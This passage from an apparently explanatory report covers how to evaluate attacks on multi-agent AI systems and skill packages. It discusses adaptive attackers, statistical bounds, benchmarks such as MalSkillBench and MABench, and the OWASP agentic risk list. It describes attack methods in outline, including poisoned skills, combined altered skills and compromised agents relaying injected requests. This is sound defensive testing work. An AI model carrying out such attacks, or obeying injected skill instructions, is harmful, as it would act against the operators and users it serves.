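For example, if a judge and a person agree on 93% of 30 decisions and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.93 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.86. This is good agreement, but 30 decisions are too few to show how well the judge handles rare kinds of harm. When the harm leaves a trace in the files, a program that checks their final state is more dependable than the judge.

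A benchmark's terms can also mislead. *MalSkillBench*, a collection for testing malware detectors, includes a generated skill only after running it in an isolated container and finding evidence of the intended behaviour. Of the 1,714 candidates that attack through written instructions, 75.8% passed. For these skills, a run also counts as a pass if the agent notices the attack and refuses. That rule makes sense for confirming that a skill contains something malicious, but it means the pass rate doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed.

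### Letting the attacker adapt

Testing against a fixed list of attacks mostly shows whether a system resists those attacks. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed will revise it, and several attacks in earlier sections worked much more often after revision. A good evaluation therefore includes an attacker, human or automated, who knows about the defences and gets a stated number of tries.

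The realistic number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone who chats with a company's public agent can try repeatedly and read each reply, whereas someone who publishes a skill usually has to commit to a finished package. Both cases are worth testing. Reporting the success rate for the first attempt and for each further attempt lets readers use the figure that fits the attacker they have in mind.

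Adaptive testing takes fewer runs than the maximum number of tries suggests, because the attacker stops after a success. With up to three tries per case, Xu and colleagues' method MAStrike ran the simulated bank an average of 1.48 times per case. AiTM, an older method that nearly always failed, averaged 2.94 runs. A tester should plan for the higher number, because an attacker will use every try against a secure system. These figures don't appear to include the earlier runs MAStrike uses to choose which agents to compromise.

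An attack found after many tries may have worked by luck. Suppose all 36 groups in the eight-agent system have a true success rate of 10% and the tester makes 20 attempts on each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 25% or more and wrongly appear to be especially vulnerable. The remedy is to rerun the most successful attacks and report only the new results. Dreadnode's tool for multi-step attacks similarly replays each successful attack from a fresh start and keeps only those that work a second time.

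### Measuring useful work as well

An evaluation should report the benign success rate alongside every attack success rate, and the benign tasks should use the same agents and tools as the attacks.

An average completion rate isn't enough, because it can hide tasks that a system almost never completes. In MABench, the systems completed between 64.8% and 72.3% of all legitimate tasks, depending on the model, but almost never completed sales department tasks that involved opening or closing a deal. The table compares these tasks with attacks that tried to get an unauthorised deal through. The last column covers the four older methods that Xu and colleagues compared with MAStrike.

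| Model | Legitimate deal tasks completed | Deal attacks, MAStrike | Deal attacks, each of four older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The systems also failed nearly all the legitimate requests, so the zeros in the last column could reflect an inability to do this kind of work rather than good protection of deals. In the simulated software company, all three models completed every legitimate coding, deployment and data task, and MAStrike succeeded in 67% to 100% of its attacks, depending on the model and the kind of attack.

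The systems carried out more harmful deals than legitimate ones, probably because the tasks differ. The legitimate ones include announcing a new sales opportunity and closing a deal with a handover, which take several steps, and the system has to call every required tool. An attack needs only one target tool. Xu and colleagues warn that their legitimate and malicious categories don't match one to one, so subtracting one column from another would be meaningless.

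A tester can avoid this problem by pairing every attack with a similar but harmless request. The attack that deletes the contracts could be paired with a properly authorised request to delete a folder of withdrawn price lists, using the same tool and the same route through the agents. Suppose six of 100 attacks on a system succeed, but the system can complete only 40 of the 100 harmless requests. If the six successful attacks are all paired with requests it can complete, its failure rate on work it can do is 15%, not 6%.

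The same rule applies to software that screens skills. *MalSkillBench* has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones, and one general-purpose detector flagged all of them. A few of the 4,000 apparent false alarms could be correct detections, though, because the benign set consists of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the registry's screening, and nobody reports checking each one by hand.

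### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester tries an attack 20 times and it never works. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, p is about 14%, so the attack could work one time in seven and still have a 5% chance of never succeeding in the test. For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of p.

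| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high for a system that strangers can contact freely. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The variety of attacks matters as much as the number of runs. If a tester writes 15 attacks and runs each one 20 times without success, the 300 runs are decent evidence about those 15 attacks, but the tester has still tried only 15 ideas. Even if the attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might write, zero successes out of 15 would mean that up to 18% of new attacks could plausibly work. In practice the sample isn't random, since a real attacker will look for ideas the tester missed. When money is limited, it is usually better to try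 more attacks with fewer repeats first, then repeat those that came close.

The eight-agent plan has the same limitation, because its 7,200 runs include only 20 for each combination of group and goal. If a combination shows no failures in 20 runs, a failure rate of up to 14% is still plausible. Pooling all the runs gives a much lower limit on the average rate, which is useful for comparing two versions of the system, but one group could still fail often even when the average is low.

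### What the existing benchmarks vary

A tester can borrow attacks from published benchmarks, but each one covers only part of the problem. One is *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which Xu and colleagues used as a source of attacks for their comparison. It contains attacks on multi-agent systems and also compares different ways of organising the agents.

| Benchmark | What varies | What stays fixed | Skills vary? | Topology varies? |
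|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-Inject, by Schmotz and colleagues | Injected instruction, its place in the skill, security policy, model | One agent with one altered skill | Yes | No |
| SkillHarm, by Ning and colleagues | Kind of harm, one session or two, model and agent software | One agent | Yes | No |
| *MalSkillBench* | Form of attack, behaviour, place in the skill, detector | Detectors judge the skills; no agent team takes part | Yes | No |
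| SkillCascade-Bench, by Zhu and colleagues | Set of altered skills, kind of cascade, model and agent product | One agent, whose skills share one context window | Yes | No |
| TAMAS | Kind of attack, scenario, model, arrangement of agents | No skill packages | No | Yes |
| MABench, by Xu and colleagues | Business, compromised agents, attacker's goal, model | A tree with three layers; no skill packages | No | No |
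| *ATLAS* | Attacker's goal, point of entry, business, model | Apparently small pipelines of three agents | No | No |

None of the seven varies skills and topology together. Ning and colleagues list multi-agent collaboration among the areas that SkillHarm doesn't yet cover. The closest match in Dreadnode's software is an example environment in which an agent can install or run a counterfeit component, so a tester can combine a supply-chain attack with delegation between agents, but only in one fixed arrangement. Arif and colleagues varied the topology by testing a tampered template in a star, a chain and an acyclic graph, but a template is not a skill that an agent chooses to load.

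As a result, no benchmark here can show whether a poisoned skill does more damage in one kind of network than in another. A small experiment could begin to answer this. The tester builds the price-list system as a chain and as a star, and in each gives the folder-tidying skill to either the Browser or the FileManager. Testing a clean and a poisoned version of the skill makes eight conditions. At 300 runs each, that is 2,400 runs, a third of the number in the eight-agent plan. If the poisoned skill is equally dangerous at the FileManager in both networks, but reaches the FileManager from the Browser only in the star, the tester knows that the link between the two agents matters as well as the skill.

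The source of the attacks also affects a benchmark's results. Besides its 703 wild skills from ClawHub, *MalSkillBench* contains 3,214 generated skills and 27 from the test suites of existing detectors. The generated skills were made to fill 108 categories because the wild ones were too alike, with two accounts having published 81% of them. When *MalSkillBench* scored detectors only on the wild skills, one detector's catch rate rose by 66 percentage points, moving it from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. No detector reliably handled every kind of malicious skill. A company choosing a detector should therefore look at the results for wild and generated skills separately.

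### The OWASP list as a checklist

Many companies will start from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project published in December 2025. Its ten risks are agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust in agents, and rogue agents.

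The list helps testers notice whole areas that a plan has left out. A team that has only tried prompt injection through web pages will see that it hasn't tested skills from outside suppliers or messages between agents. The list also gives testers, managers and customers shared names for the risks.

The list is less useful as proof that testing is complete. Its ten items are kinds of risk and don't specify which agents to compromise, how many routes to try or how often to repeat a test, so a team could tick an item after one easy test. The table gives examples for the four items closest to skill-based and topology-based attacks.

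| Risk | A test that might earn a tick | An attack that the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Scan each skill before installation | Three altered skills that do harm only together |
| Memory and context poisoning | Plant false text in memory and run one task | A misleading log that becomes a skill and takes effect weeks later |
| Insecure communication between agents | Check that each agent verifies who sent a message | An honest agent that passes on a request from a web page |
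| Cascading failures | Send one false message down a chain | Two compromised agents whose false reports agree |

The items also overlap. One poisoned skill could come from an outside supplier, change the agent's goal, misuse a tool and run unexpected code. A team that counts this as four tested risks overstates its coverage.

Tools that map their tests to the list can leave gaps as well. Dreadnode sorts its attack goals into eight categories and assigns each one an OWASP code. If each category has a single code, a campaign that covers all eight reaches at most eight of the ten risks. A team can get more from the list by recording the entry agent, path, compromise budget and number of runs tested for each item, because blank entries make gaps easier to spot than ticks alone do. OWASP has a separate Agentic Skills Top 10, which may be a better starting point for the supply chain item.

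### When to test again

A test result describes one version of a system. The following changes can make it out of date:

- A new model or new agent software, including an update that the provider makes under the same name.
- A new or changed skill. Adding a thirteenth skill to a set of 12 creates 12 new pairs and 66 new triples, even if the new skill is harmless by itself.
- A new agent or link. A ninth agent adds nine groups of one or two, which means 1,800 more runs in the plan above. A new link may add no groups, but it can open a short route to a privileged agent.
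- New permissions, or a looser sandbox. Attempts that failed earlier only because the software blocked them may now succeed.
- A change to a system prompt, a security policy or the rules for approving actions.
- A new kind of attack. Nothing in the system has changed in this case, but the old tests didn't include it.

How much of the plan to rerun depends on what changed. If only the FileManager's skill has changed, the tester can begin with the pairs that include this skill and the routes to or from the FileManager. A new model affects every agent that uses it, so it justifies a much broader retest.

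Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Agents that write their own skills alter their libraries as they work, and a skill may fetch a web page whose owner has since edited it. To catch these changes, the operator needs to run checks on a regular schedule as well as in response to listed triggers. Comparing the hashes of installed skills each night takes little effort and reveals changed files.

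Attacks that worked in the past are a natural starting point for a retest, because they show whether an old weakness has returned. They shouldn't be the only attacks tested, because developers will have patched the system against those particular attacks, and it can resist all of them while remaining open to a slightly different one. Small changes in the success rate are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a tester needs about 435 runs each on the old and new versions. With 20 runs on each, an increase from one success to two would match those rates, but could easily be due to chance.
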